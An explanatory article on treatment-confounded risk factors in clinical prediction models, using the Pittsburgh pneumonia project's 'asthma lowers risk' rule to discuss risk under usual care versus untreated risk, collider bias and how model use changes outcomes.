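# Treatment-confounded risk factors in clinical prediction: the asthma-pneumonia paradox

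## The pneumonia study in which the asthma rule was found

A treatment-confounded risk factor is a medical condition whose danger a prediction model underestimates because patients with the condition receive effective treatment that other patients do not get. Such models are trained on hospital records, which show how patients fared after treatment. If a condition reliably prompts good treatment, its apparent effect on the risk of death shrinks, sometimes so far that the condition looks protective. The prediction can harm patients if a hospital uses it to decide who gets the treatment.

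The best-known example comes from a pneumonia project of the mid-1990s. One of the project's computer programs found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than the others. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, and the project's doctors thought that asthmatics had probably received faster and more intensive care. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, gave the familiar version of the story to introduce a kind of model whose workings a person can understand. The project's own papers, from 1995, 1997 and 2005, describe the data and the models in detail but do not mention the asthma rule.

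### A model for deciding who could stay at home

The Cost-Effective HealthCare project, based at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, aimed to cut the cost of treating community-acquired pneumonia, which is pneumonia caught outside hospital. Its members included physicians studying pneumonia outcomes and machine-learning researchers from Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, by Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), described a model that a physician could consult when unsure whether to admit a patient. Ideally, it would have few enough inputs to be calculated on a sheet of paper. The clinicians required that about 99% of the patients it classified as low risk survive.

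In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) reported that more than 3 million Americans had pneumonia each year, with over 900,000 hospital admissions in 1987 and costs above $3 billion. Treating mild cases at home would cost less and be more comfortable for patients.

The project used a commercial database of hospital stays that the company MediQual had compiled mainly to compare death rates between hospitals. The study included 14,199 adults with pneumonia discharged from 78 hospitals in 23 US states between July 1987 and December 1988. The researchers excluded patients with AIDS or a positive HIV test and anyone who had been in hospital during the previous week. From more than 250 recorded findings, clinical experts picked 46 that they knew or suspected were related to mortality. Asthma was one of them, recorded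 as yes or no. The others included age, cancer, breathing rate, blood chemistry and the chest X-ray.

Every patient in the data was an inpatient, so the records included no one whom a doctor had sent home instead of admitting. None of the 46 variables recorded treatment, so a model could not directly distinguish patients who survived because of intensive care from those who would have survived without it. The database also treated any finding not mentioned in the chart as normal, so "no asthma" included patients whose asthma nobody had written down.

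In all, 1,542 of the patients (10.86%) died in hospital within 60 days. The researchers counted patients who left hospital alive as survivors, even if they died later.

### How the project measured prediction

A risk prediction model uses what is known about a patient to estimate the chance of some outcome, in this case death. Researchers fit the model to one set of patients, the training set, and then check its predictions on different patients, the test set. The Pittsburgh group randomly chose 9,847 patients for training and kept 4,352 for testing.

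Many such models work in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. With 1,542 deaths and 12,657 survivors, the odds of death in these data were about 0.12, or roughly one death for every eight survivors. Log odds are the natural logarithm of that number, here about −2.1. Logistic regression, the standard statistical method in medical studies of this kind, adds up contributions on the log-odds scale:

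log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

where p is the probability of death, each x is a finding and each b is the weight the method has learned for it. An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. For a yes-or-no finding such as asthma, in a model without interaction terms, raising e to the power b gives the odds ratio between patients who have the finding and otherwise identical patients who do not. A positive weight means an odds ratio above 1 and higher risk; a negative weight means an odds ratio below 1 and lower risk. To take an invented case, a weight of −0.5 on asthma corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.61, and would bring a patient with a 10% predicted chance of death down to about 6%.

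The most common summary of a model's accuracy is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of patients who died that the model correctly flags as high risk against the share of survivors it wrongly flags, as the threshold for high risk varies. The AUC is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

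No score on this test set, including the AUC, could have revealed the asthma problem, because the test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and received the same kind of care. If asthmatics survived more often in the training set, they would tend to do so in the test set too, and a model that had learned this pattern would score higher.

### Eight methods with similar error rates

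Cooper and colleagues compared eight methods. Logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour method, which predicts from the most similar past patients, came from statistics. The other six came from machine learning: a neural network, a rule learner, a simple Bayesian classifier, two methods that search for networks showing how variables depend on each other, and a tree-like method called hierarchical mixtures of experts.

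The researchers measured each model's error rate as the share of deaths among the patients it ranked safest. This is closer to the decision at hand than AUC, which they did not report. For all eight methods, fewer than 1.5% of the patients ranked in roughly the safest 30% had died. From the safest 10% to the safest 60%, the models' error rates were all within one percentage point of each other. Logistic regression did not differ significantly from any other method at any level. The researchers estimated that a future study would need between 27,419 and about 2.6 million cases to reliably distinguish logistic regression from the other methods.

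A difference of one percentage point matters more when the error rates are only 1 or 2%. Still, nobody could show from these patients' data that the neural network would send home a safer group than logistic regression would.

The methods differed far more in how easily a person could read them. The neural network used every variable and had about 600 weights. Cooper and colleagues called it a weakness that the network was a black box, since it is hard to see what a trained network has learned or to add medical knowledge that the training data lack. The rule learner produced rules that a person could read. One published example predicts survival for a patient under 23 whose blood oxygen is above a certain level, and another predicts death for a patient with very low blood pressure.

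A finished rule set contained between 90 and 427 such rules. When some rules predicted survival and others death, the program added up the strengths of the rules on each side and chose the outcome with the larger total. Ambrosino and colleagues tuned this procedure by penalizing missed deaths more heavily than false alarms. With a penalty 30 times as large, their rules placed 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients, about a third, in the low-risk group. Of those, 15 had died, which met the clinicians' 99% standard. In a system like this, a rule linking asthma to survival would count toward a low-risk classification for every asthmatic it covered.

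### The rule and the decision it prompted

Caruana and colleagues report that the rule learner produced a rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. They describe it as a true pattern in the data. Asthmatics who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana and colleagues say the asthmatics' risk would have been much higher without hospital treatment. The project was meant to keep low-risk patients out of hospital, so following a model that rated asthmatics as low risk would have meant withholding the care that was keeping them alive.

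Caruana (2017) recounts in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the rule turned up one night and the researchers raised it with the doctors at the next project meeting. After some thought, the doctors said it was probably a real pattern. In Caruana's account, asthmatics probably went straight into hospital, and possibly even into intensive care. They probably also watched their breathing more closely than other people and sought help sooner.

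The explanation began as the considered opinion of experienced clinicians, given in conversation, and the 2015 statement of it is more certain than that basis supports. No published count shows how many asthmatics in these data went to intensive care or how soon they arrived. All 14,199 patients were in hospital, so if the pattern arose among them, hospital admission alone cannot explain it. Doctors would have to have treated asthmatics faster or more intensively, or the cause would have to be something other than treatment.

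The rule cast doubt on the neural network, the project's most accurate model. Nobody had looked inside the network to see how it treated asthma, but the researchers reasoned that a more powerful learner, given the same records, would have found the same pattern. Caruana and colleagues write that "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too", but in his August 2017 slides, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana writes "probably".

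The team ruled out the network because they worried it had problems they did not know about. They knew of several ways to correct a network for a known problem such as the asthma pattern. The 2015 paper gives pregnancy as a hypothetical example. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and no one would have noticed before its predictions led to advice to send them home. The worry looks reasonable in hindsight, because when Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable additive model to the 14,199 patients, it reproduced the asthma pattern and also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk.

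The project therefore went forward with logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, as the rule learner had, but a person could see the negative weight on asthma and correct it by changing it to zero or to a positive number.

No hospital ever used the neural network on patients, so no asthmatic was sent home or died because of it. The asthma case consists of a pattern in data and a judgement about the harm that would have followed if doctors had acted on it.

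### What the project's own papers recorded

The 2015 account cites Ambrosino and colleagues for the rule-based method. Their paper lists asthma among the patient attributes and prints two sample rules, neither of which involves asthma. The 1997 comparison also lists asthma as a variable but reports no finding about it. Neither paper mentions a decision to reject the neural network.

Both papers, however, openly state the assumption that let the asthma problem arise. Ambrosino and colleagues wrote that because the database held only inpatients, a model trained on it had really learned to predict a low or high risk of dying in hospital, so they relabelled their two classes "low risk" and "high risk". To use these predictions for advice about home treatment, they had to assume that patients who rarely die in hospital would not die more often at home. Cooper and colleagues stated the same assumption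 two years later and said they needed it for pragmatic reasons. If the doctors' explanation is right, asthma is a counterexample, since asthmatics had a low death rate in hospital because they were there, or at least because of what happened to them there.

In the 1997 paper, Cooper and colleagues also considered how to avoid the assumption. The ideal data would come from a trial that assigned patients at random to hospital or home. They rejected this as unethical because some severely ill patients would be sent home when their own doctors would have admitted them, and would fare worse there. They proposed instead to randomise clinicians, giving only some of them access to the prediction model when deciding where to treat a patient. The result would support using the model if those clinicians' patients stayed at home more often and had no more deaths or serious illness than the other patients.

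A trial of that design would measure how patients fare when doctors act on the predictions, which no test set of inpatients can do. It could still miss a problem like asthma, because if the model harmed one group of patients and had no effect on the rest or helped them, the average outcome might show no difference. The researchers also planned to use newer records that covered both inpatients and outpatients, and to predict outcomes separately for each place of treatment.

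*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used those newer records. It covered 2,287 patients seen between 1991 and 1994 at five institutions in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, including some treated at home. This paper does not report the asthma rule either. Asthma was among the available variables, but neither the final set of 35 rules, which used 22 variables, nor the final logistic regression, which used 102, included it. The rule more likely came from the data on the 14,199 inpatients, from which the 2015 model learned the same pattern.

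The story's absence from these papers is weak evidence against it, because all three are about predictive performance and none prints a full set of rules. Caruana co-authored the 1997 and 2005 papers, so his account is that of a participant. The 2015 paper's acknowledgments list both Cooper and the project's pneumonia specialist, Michael Fine, for help with the data and model. There is good evidence that the data contain the pattern, but the accounts of the meeting, the doctors' reasoning and the reasons for dropping the network rest on recollection.

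### How much accuracy the project gave up

Caruana and colleagues present the choice of logistic regression over the neural network as a real sacrifice of accuracy. They report that on one dataset the neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On the 14,199 inpatients, the gap was about 0.02. Their account seems at first to conflict with the 1997 finding that all eight methods performed almost alike.

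The smaller figure is easy to reconcile. A difference of 0.02 in how well two models rank all patients is compatible with error rates within a point of each other among the safest ones. (The 2015 table of results that accompanies the figure gives logistic regression 0.843 and has no entry for a neural network.)

The larger gap matches the 2005 paper, where a specially trained neural network scored 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774, but that comparison involved different patients and a different outcome. Cooper and colleagues predicted what they called a dire outcome, defined as death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. The test set had only 686 patients, 79 of whom had such an outcome. Logistic regression scored 0.829 when trained on 800 patients and 0.828 on 1,200, but fell to 0.774 on the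 full 1,601. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the way the procedure selected its variables may have caused the drop. The network's score was only about 0.03 above logistic regression's best. The rule learner scored 0.851 on the full training set, which was not significantly worse than the network.

The project's own papers suggest that it lost little predictive performance by choosing an interpretable model. The gap between 0.86 and 0.77 cited at the start of the 2015 paper overstates that loss.

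The 2005 paper, by contrast, named the neural network as the best predictor and estimated that following its recommendations in US emergency departments would reduce admissions enough to save about $1.5 billion a year in 1994 dollars. The estimate again depended on the home-treatment assumption, in a stronger form, that any patient for whom the model recommended home treatment would have had the same outcome at home as the patient actually had. Cooper and colleagues thought this more tenable because the model recommended home treatment only for patients at very low predicted risk and took many of their characteristics into account. They also cited a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving clinicians the output of a different mortality model reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients.

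A low predicted risk does not show that a patient can safely be sent home if treatment is what made the risk low. Of the 394 test patients who would have been sent home based on the network's predictions, five (1.3%) had a dire outcome, compared with 1.8% of the patients whom doctors actually treated at home. But doctors had admitted 132 of those 394 to hospital, and the paper acknowledges that no one knows how those 132 would have fared at home.

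## Risk under usual care and risk without treatment

The Pittsburgh records show how patients fared under the care they received, but a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know how that person would fare without admission. A condition such as asthma can lower a patient's risk under usual care while raising the risk without admission.

### Two risks for the same patient

Let X stand for everything the model knows about a patient, such as age, asthma and blood pressure, and let Y = 1 mean that the patient dies. A model fitted to hospital records estimates

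P(Y = 1 | X)

which is the chance of death among patients with characteristics X, given the way doctors treated such patients in the training data. This is the risk under usual care.

Now let A stand for the treatment in question, with A = 1 for patients who received it and A = 0 for patients who did not. Statisticians write Yᵃ for the outcome a patient would have if doctors set the treatment to a, whatever they did in reality. The risk under that treatment is

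P(Yᵃ = 1 | X)

and when a = 0 it is the untreated risk. "Untreated" refers only to the treatment under discussion, so a pneumonia patient who does without intensive care may still be getting antibiotics on a ward. An estimate of P(Yᵃ = 1 | X) for a named treatment is called a prediction under intervention.

The two risks are linked by the treatment policy, the pattern by which clinicians gave treatment to different patients. Write π(X) for the share of patients with characteristics X whom doctors treated. Following van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, the risk under usual care is an average of the risks with and without treatment, weighted by the policy:

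P(Y = 1 | X) = (1 − π(X)) · P(Y⁰ = 1 | X) + π(X) · P(Y¹ = 1 | X)

The formula holds if X includes everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the patient's outcome. The policy π affects the prediction even when the model has no treatment variable, as in the pneumonia project. If doctors change π, the risk under usual care changes too, even though the disease is the same.

Many developers leave treatment out of their models. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, describe the resulting prediction as risk "under current care" and explain why it is a poor guide to treatment. A high risk under current care does not show that more aggressive treatment would help, because the model does not estimate risk under that treatment. Acting on a low risk is more dangerous, because good treatment may have made it low. They give the pneumonia model and QRISK3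 as examples.

QRISK3 estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years, and British family doctors use it when deciding whether to prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol. Its developers studied people who were not taking statins at the start and ignored any statins they began later. *Treatment Drop-in* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) is named for this situation, in which patients start treatment after the prediction but before the outcome. The paper points out that doctors who offer treatment to people with high scores implicitly read the score as the risk without treatment. QRISK3 underestimates that risk to the extent that statins begun during the study prevented heart attacks and strokes.

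Risk under usual care can be much lower than risk without treatment. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, estimated both risks for 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis, 749 of whom later received a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old on haemodialysis, the risk of dying within ten years was about 43% with transplants allocated as they were at the time. Without any transplants, it would have been 59 to 62%, depending on the estimation method. The model predicted risk from only age and type of dialysis, and its developers meant it as an illustration, not for use in clinics.

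The gap was smaller for a 70-year-old, because fewer patients of that age received transplants. A model that ignores transplants therefore makes youth look more protective than it would be if nobody received a transplant. Transplants went more often to younger patients, who were already at lower risk, and widened the difference in risk between the age groups. If the doctors' explanation of the asthma rule is right, intensive care went to the patients at higher risk and lowered their risk below that of other patients.

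### The path from asthma to survival

According to the doctors, asthma itself makes pneumonia more dangerous, but it also leads doctors to send the patient to intensive care, which lowers mortality. A model trained only on data about asthma and death estimates the combined effect.

Intensive care is a mediator here, meaning a variable through which a cause produces part of its effect. *An Introduction to Causal Modelling* (Baishya and Srinivasan, 2025) defines a confounder, by contrast, as a variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome and does not lie on the causal path between them. In its example, the confounder is how sick heart patients are before treatment. Doctors give aspirin more often to patients who are already likely to die, so aspirin can appear to increase deaths when it in fact prevents them.

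Asthma is a confounder in a study of how intensive care affects pneumonia patients, because it influences both who gets intensive care and who dies. If the study is instead about the effect of asthma, intensive care is a mediator. The pneumonia model's error concerns asthma, so "mediated" would be the stricter word. "Confounded" is customary, and it fits in the looser sense that the estimate for asthma mixes the effect of the disease with the effect of the care.

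The distinction between a confounder and a mediator matters because an association that runs through a mediator is causal, while one created by a confounder is not. If the doctors were right, having asthma did improve a pneumonia patient's chances of survival in those hospitals, and more records from them would only have confirmed it. The model did not estimate how asthmatics would fare without the extra care. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues liken this untreated risk to a controlled direct effect in mediation analysis, which is the effect that remains when the mediator is held at a fixed value, in this case no treatment.

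### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented for a case in which asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous under either kind of care, intensive care helps everyone, and doctors send nearly all asthmatics to intensive care.

| | Without asthma | With asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality under standard care | 12% | 20% |
| Mortality under intensive care | 6% | 8% |
| Share of patients given intensive care | 10% | 95% |
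| Observed mortality | 11.4% | 8.6% |

The last row follows from the other three:

without asthma: 0.90 × 12% + 0.10 × 6% = 11.4%

with asthma: 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 8% = 8.6%

The odds ratio for asthma in these records is about 0.73, so a logistic regression with asthma as its only variable would give it a weight of −0.31. If every patient had received standard care, the odds ratio would have been about 1.83 and the weight +0.61. The negative weight correctly reflects the records, in which asthmatics died at a lower rate than other patients.

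### When the sign reverses

A little algebra shows how strong the treatment effect has to be. For any group of patients, let r be the untreated risk, π the share whom doctors treated, and B the average amount by which treatment lowered the risk of those who received it. Observed mortality in the group is then

r − πB

The product πB is the group's average treatment benefit, counting patients who went without treatment as having gained nothing. Use the subscript 1 for patients with the condition and 0 for patients without it. The observed difference between the groups is

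(r₁ − r₀) − (π₁B₁ − π₀B₀)

If the condition is dangerous, r₁ is greater than r₀. The condition will nevertheless look protective whenever

π₁B₁ − π₀B₀ > r₁ − r₀

that is, whenever the difference in average treatment benefit exceeds the difference in untreated risk. This is the condition for a sign reversal.

In the invented example, asthma raises untreated risk by 8 percentage points. Intensive care lowers an asthmatic's risk by 12 points, and 95% of asthmatics receive it, so their average benefit is 11.4 points. It lowers other patients' risk by 6 points, but only 10% of them receive it, so their average benefit is 0.6 points. Asthmatics therefore benefit by 10.8 points more on average, which is greater than their 8 points of added risk, and their observed mortality is 2.8 points lower than other patients'.

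Of those 10.8 points, 10.2 come from doctors sending asthmatics to intensive care at a rate 85 percentage points higher than other patients, and 0.6 come from the treatment's larger effect on asthmatics. If doctors had sent the same share of both groups to intensive care, asthma would still have looked harmful, whatever that share was. With different numbers, a treatment could make asthma look protective even at equal rates, but only if it worked so much better in asthmatics that treated asthmatics were at lower risk than other treated patients.

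The reversal also depends on how many asthmatics go to intensive care. With everything else in the table unchanged, asthma looks protective only if more than about 72% of them do. If 50% did, their observed mortality would be 14%, and the model would correctly rate asthma as a risk but understate it, an error known as attenuation.

Doctors are most likely to treat a condition aggressively when they know it is dangerous. The inequality therefore suggests that a model is most likely to underestimate the danger of the conditions that medicine treats best. Without figures on the Pittsburgh asthmatics' care, nobody can tell whether the inequality held for them.

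### Why a test set cannot reveal the error

Besides the AUC, developers usually check a model's calibration, which is whether the predicted risks match the observed rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 10% of the patients with a predicted risk of 10% die. Like the AUC, calibration cannot reveal the asthma problem, because doctors treated the test patients under the same policy as the training patients.

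Suppose the invented hospital has a test set of 1,000 asthmatics and 9,000 other patients, and that 86 asthmatics and 1,026 others die, exactly as expected under usual care. A model that has learned the risks under usual care predicts those numbers, so it is perfectly calibrated. A model that had somehow learned the untreated risks would predict 200 deaths among the asthmatics and 1,080 among the others. It would appear to more than double the asthmatics' risk, even though it is the better guide to who needs intensive care.

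The AUC is also higher for the wrong model. With asthma as the only variable, the usual-care model scores about 0.51 and the untreated-risk model about 0.49, which is worse than guessing. If every patient had received standard care, the usual-care model would have scored about 0.47 and the untreated-risk model about 0.53.

Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, state the problem in terms of squared error. An ordinary test averages the squared difference between the prediction and Y, the outcome that occurred. For a treatment decision, the relevant average replaces Y with Yᵃ, the outcome that would occur under treatment a. The records contain Yᵃ only for patients who received treatment a, so any estimate of this average requires assumptions about how doctors chose whom to treat.

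Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, showed the effect first in simulated data, where they knew both potential outcomes for each of 100,000 cases. They created two groups with the same untreated risk and a treatment that cut everyone's risk by 90%. One group received the treatment 71% of the time and the other 40%. They then trained one model on all the observed outcomes and another to predict the outcome without treatment. The first model performed better when both were evaluated on observed outcomes, but worse when they were evaluated on the true untreated outcomes.

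Coston and colleagues repeated the comparison on more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which calls to investigate, and an investigation can prevent further harm. The outcome was whether someone reported the family again within six months. The ordinary model again performed better on observed outcomes, and the model of risk without investigation seemed to overestimate the risk. The ranking reversed when the researchers estimated what would have happened without any investigations.

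That estimate assumes that the records captured everything relevant that influenced the screening decisions, which nobody can test. So Coston and colleagues also looked at cases in which social workers later removed a child from home, assuming that social workers can recognise serious risk. If staff had investigated the half of calls that each model scored highest, they would have missed nearly half of these cases using the ordinary model and 27% using the other. The ordinary model predicted removal slightly worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.48, compared with 0.62 for the other. As in the asthma case, the model gave low scores to people who needed help, but here the evidence goes beyond experts' recollections.

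Testing the model at a second hospital helps only if the doctors there follow a different policy. In the invented example, if the second hospital sent 30% of its asthmatics to intensive care, mortality among its asthmatics would be 16.4%, nearly double the predicted 8.6%. The mismatch would show that the hospitals differed, but not how. If the second hospital followed the same policy as the first, its results would match the original predictions.

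### The same prediction for an insurer and a doctor

An insurer forecasting deaths among the 10,000 patients in the invented test set should use the risks under usual care. They give 1,112 deaths, which is correct if doctors carry on as before. The untreated risks give 1,280, which is 168 too many. Caruana made this point in his 2017 slides, where he said the pneumonia model was good for health insurers but needed repair before anyone used it for hospital admissions. His later slides, *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, describe the unrepaired model as correct for actuarial use.

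As van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues explain, a model that ignores treatment carries over to new patients only if doctors treat a similar proportion of each subgroup it distinguishes as they did among the patients used to develop it. Even the insurer's forecast for next year could fail if intensive care beds became scarce and asthmatics lost their priority.

A doctor who wants to send the safest patients home would start with the asthmatics, because their predicted death rate is lower (8.6% versus 11.4%). Even if care at home were as good as standard care on a ward, 20% of the asthmatics sent home would die, which is 200 deaths per 1,000 instead of 86. The 8.6% prediction was accurate for asthmatics who were going to receive intensive care, and sending them home removes that care.

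Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, object to the way people usually tell the asthma story. They argue that the model estimated how likely a patient was to survive with usual inpatient care, while its users wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive at home. They think later authors overlooked the project's stated assumption that the two probabilities would be similar for low-risk patients, and instead blamed machine learning or distorted data. Caruana and colleagues (2015) do write that models "incorrectly learn" that asthma lowers risk, although they also call the pattern true. Lasko and colleagues' description is better, because "asthma lowers risk" is true of those patients under usual inpatient care and becomes an error when someone uses it to decide what care to give.

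Whether a risk factor is treatment-confounded therefore depends on the decision as well as the model, and the same weight on asthma could be harmless for one decision and dangerous for another. For a choice between intensive care and a ward, the relevant risk is mortality on the ward. For a choice between hospital and home, it is mortality at home, which the Pittsburgh inpatient data did not contain for anyone.

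Models of usual-care risk are still the norm in at least some specialties. A recent review, *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, found that most available models in that field estimate prognosis under observed care, and warned against treating them as validated tools for choosing a therapy. Choosing a therapy calls for estimates of the patient's risk under each option. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) gives the example of a patient who wants to compare the risk of heart disease with statins, with a healthier lifestyle, and with no change. Such estimates are hard to produce from hospital records, but they are one possible fix for the asthma problem.

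### What happens once doctors act on the predictions

When doctors start to follow a model, they change π, and the risk under usual care changes with it. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues call this the prediction paradox, in which predictions based on past practice change that practice and may stop being true as a result.

Suppose doctors in the invented hospital begin giving asthmatics standard care because the model rates them as low risk, and change nothing for anyone else. Mortality among asthmatics rises from 8.6% to 20%. The model is now badly calibrated for asthmatics, and its AUC falls from about 0.51 to 0.46. No test set could have revealed this error, and it became visible only because patients died as a result of it.

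The harm may still escape notice if the condition is rare. With 100 asthmatics among 10,000 patients, the new policy would cause about 11 deaths beyond the expected 1,137, an increase of 1%. A hospital that monitored only its overall death rate would probably attribute the increase to chance. To find the problem, it would have to check the asthmatics separately, which it would be unlikely to do unless it already suspected a problem with asthma.

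A drop in accuracy is also ambiguous. van Amsterdam and colleagues analysed a simplified setting with one yes-or-no characteristic and a past policy of treating either everyone or no one. If a hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only patients with a high predicted risk, withholding an effective treatment from the rest harms them and lowers the AUC. If it used to treat no one and now treats the high-risk patients, an effective treatment helps them but also lowers the AUC, because patients predicted to die now survive. Withdrawing every model whose accuracy fell would therefore remove some that were saving lives.

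A model's accuracy can even improve when its use harms patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a cancer centre that reserves palliative radiotherapy for patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a poor predicted outcome, so they no longer receive it. But their tumours respond better to radiation, so without it they die sooner, as the model predicted. The model then separates them from other patients better than before. This kind of self-fulfilling prophecy arises only when doctors withhold an effective treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome. A treatment-confounded risk factor instead leads doctors to withhold it from patients with a good predicted outcome, so the harm contradicts the prediction.

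Stable calibration is no reassurance either. In the same setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model calibrated before doctors adopt it stays calibrated afterwards only if the treatment policy does not change, or changes solely for patients whom the treatment does not affect. In that setting, a model that improves treatment decisions must therefore make its own predictions less accurate for the patients it helps. They conclude that hospitals should monitor treatment and patient outcomes as well as accuracy. They think the best test is a trial that randomises clinicians, much like the one the Pittsburgh group proposed in 1997.

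Retraining the model on newer records, a common response to falling accuracy, would not permanently correct its predictions in the invented hospital. The new records would show 20% of asthmatics dying, so the retrained model would predict a high risk for them. Doctors who followed it would send asthmatics back to intensive care, and their mortality would fall to about 8.6% again. The next retrained model would then predict that asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia.

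## Other reasons a harmful condition can look protective

Effective treatment is only one reason a model may learn that a dangerous condition lowers risk. Hospitals may also have admitted the Pittsburgh asthmatics with milder pneumonia than other patients, and many of them might have recovered at home. But if extra care kept them alive, sending them home would endanger them. The model could give asthma the same negative weight in either case, so a hospital cannot tell from the weight alone whom it can safely send home.

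### A treatment that looks harmful

The pneumonia models had no treatment variable. Adding one can make a helpful treatment look harmful, as in the earlier aspirin example. This error is called confounding by indication.

Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues give an example from PREDICT, a model of the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease developed from the primary-care records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. A woman smokes and has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and a total-to-HDL cholesterol ratio of 1.1. Her predicted risk is 11% if she takes blood-pressure medication and 8% if she does not. The likely explanation is that people who take the medication have had high blood pressure in the past, which the model does not include and which raises their risk even when medication has brought their pressure down to 120. The difference is therefore not evidence that she would be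 safer without the medication.

Unlike the pneumonia models, which include asthma but not the treatment it prompted, PREDICT includes the treatment but not the reason for it. In both cases, doctors treated the patients they were worried about, and acting on a naive reading of the model would take an effective treatment away from people who need it.

Some developers use only untreated patients, hoping to estimate the risk without treatment. The estimated risk for the woman in the example would still be about 8%, because the untreated people in the records would still be those with the healthier pasts. Other developers use only treated patients. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of prognosis with ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 included only patients who had received ECMO, yet 11 were meant to help doctors decide whether to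 start it.

### Smoking and covid-19 deaths

During the covid-19 pandemic, researchers used OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing British primary-care records, to model deaths from the disease among more than 17 million adults. Their model gave current smokers a lower risk than non-smokers. The researchers warned against reading this result as cause and effect, but van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues recount that policy-makers at first interpreted it that way, and that France almost left smokers out of its policies for shielding vulnerable people.

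The model also included respiratory disease, which smoking causes. Comparing smokers with non-smokers who have the same respiratory diseases leaves out the harm that smoking does by causing those diseases, so smoking looks less dangerous than it is. But this cannot make smoking look protective unless the rest of its effect really is protective.

A second mechanism can make a harmful factor look protective. A non-smoker with lung disease must have developed it for a reason other than smoking, perhaps a genetic susceptibility that also makes covid-19 more dangerous. Among people with lung disease, smokers are then less likely to have the susceptibility, so they look safer. Statisticians call lung disease a collider here, a variable that two others influence. Holding a collider fixed creates an association between its causes even if they are unrelated in the whole population.

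The pneumonia data included several variables that asthma can affect, such as wheezing, breathing rate and blood oxygen. A regression or additive model that contains them estimates asthma's contribution among patients who are breathing equally well, so it may understate asthma's danger. Adjusting for these variables cannot explain the original rule, at least as Caruana and colleagues print it, because asthma is the rule's only condition and nothing else is held fixed.

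### Who gets into the data

Babies whose mothers smoked are more likely to die than other babies, but among babies with a low birth weight, they are less likely to die. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (Piccininni and Stensrud, 2026) describes this birth-weight paradox as a standard example of a strange finding that researchers attribute to a collider, in this case birth weight. Smoking lowers birth weight, but so do birth defects and other conditions that are much more deadly. A light baby whose mother did not smoke is more likely to have one of those conditions than a light baby whose mother did. Smoking can therefore look protective among light babies even if it harms every baby it affects.

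Hospital admission can work in the same way as low birth weight. Doctors who consider asthma dangerous may admit an asthmatic with mild pneumonia and send a similar patient without asthma home. In an invented example, 1,000 asthmatics and 1,000 other people catch pneumonia, and 200 in each group are severely ill. With hospital care, 24% of the severely ill asthmatics would die, compared with 20% of the other severely ill patients. Among the mildly ill, 3% of asthmatics and 2% of the others would die, so asthma raises the risk at both levels of severity. Doctors admit all the severely ill patients and all the asthmatics, but only a fifth of the mildly ill patients without asthma. In the hospital's records, 72 of the 1,000 asthmatics die (7.2%), compared with about 43 of the 360 other patients (12%).

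Asthma looks protective here even though asthmatics receive no better care than anyone else in the hospital. The 7.2% is low because most of the asthmatics were never very ill.

Piccininni and Stensrud proved that selection does not bias the comparison when the two causes of selection act through independent mechanisms. For hospital admission, asthma would have to multiply the chance of admission by the same factor in mild and severe pneumonia. This is unlikely in practice, because doctors admit nearly all severely ill patients anyway and asthma can change the decision only for milder cases.

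### What the other patients have

A harmful condition can look protective in hospital data because the patients without it are also ill, and their illnesses may be worse. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* is a study of 2,469 people in intensive care with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Within 28 days, 21.6% of those with stable asthma had died, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. The patients without asthma may have had worse illnesses, so the difference does not show that asthma helps people survive sepsis. Even AIDS could look protective in an intensive care unit if the patients with AIDS were there for a treatable infection and most of the others had something deadlier.

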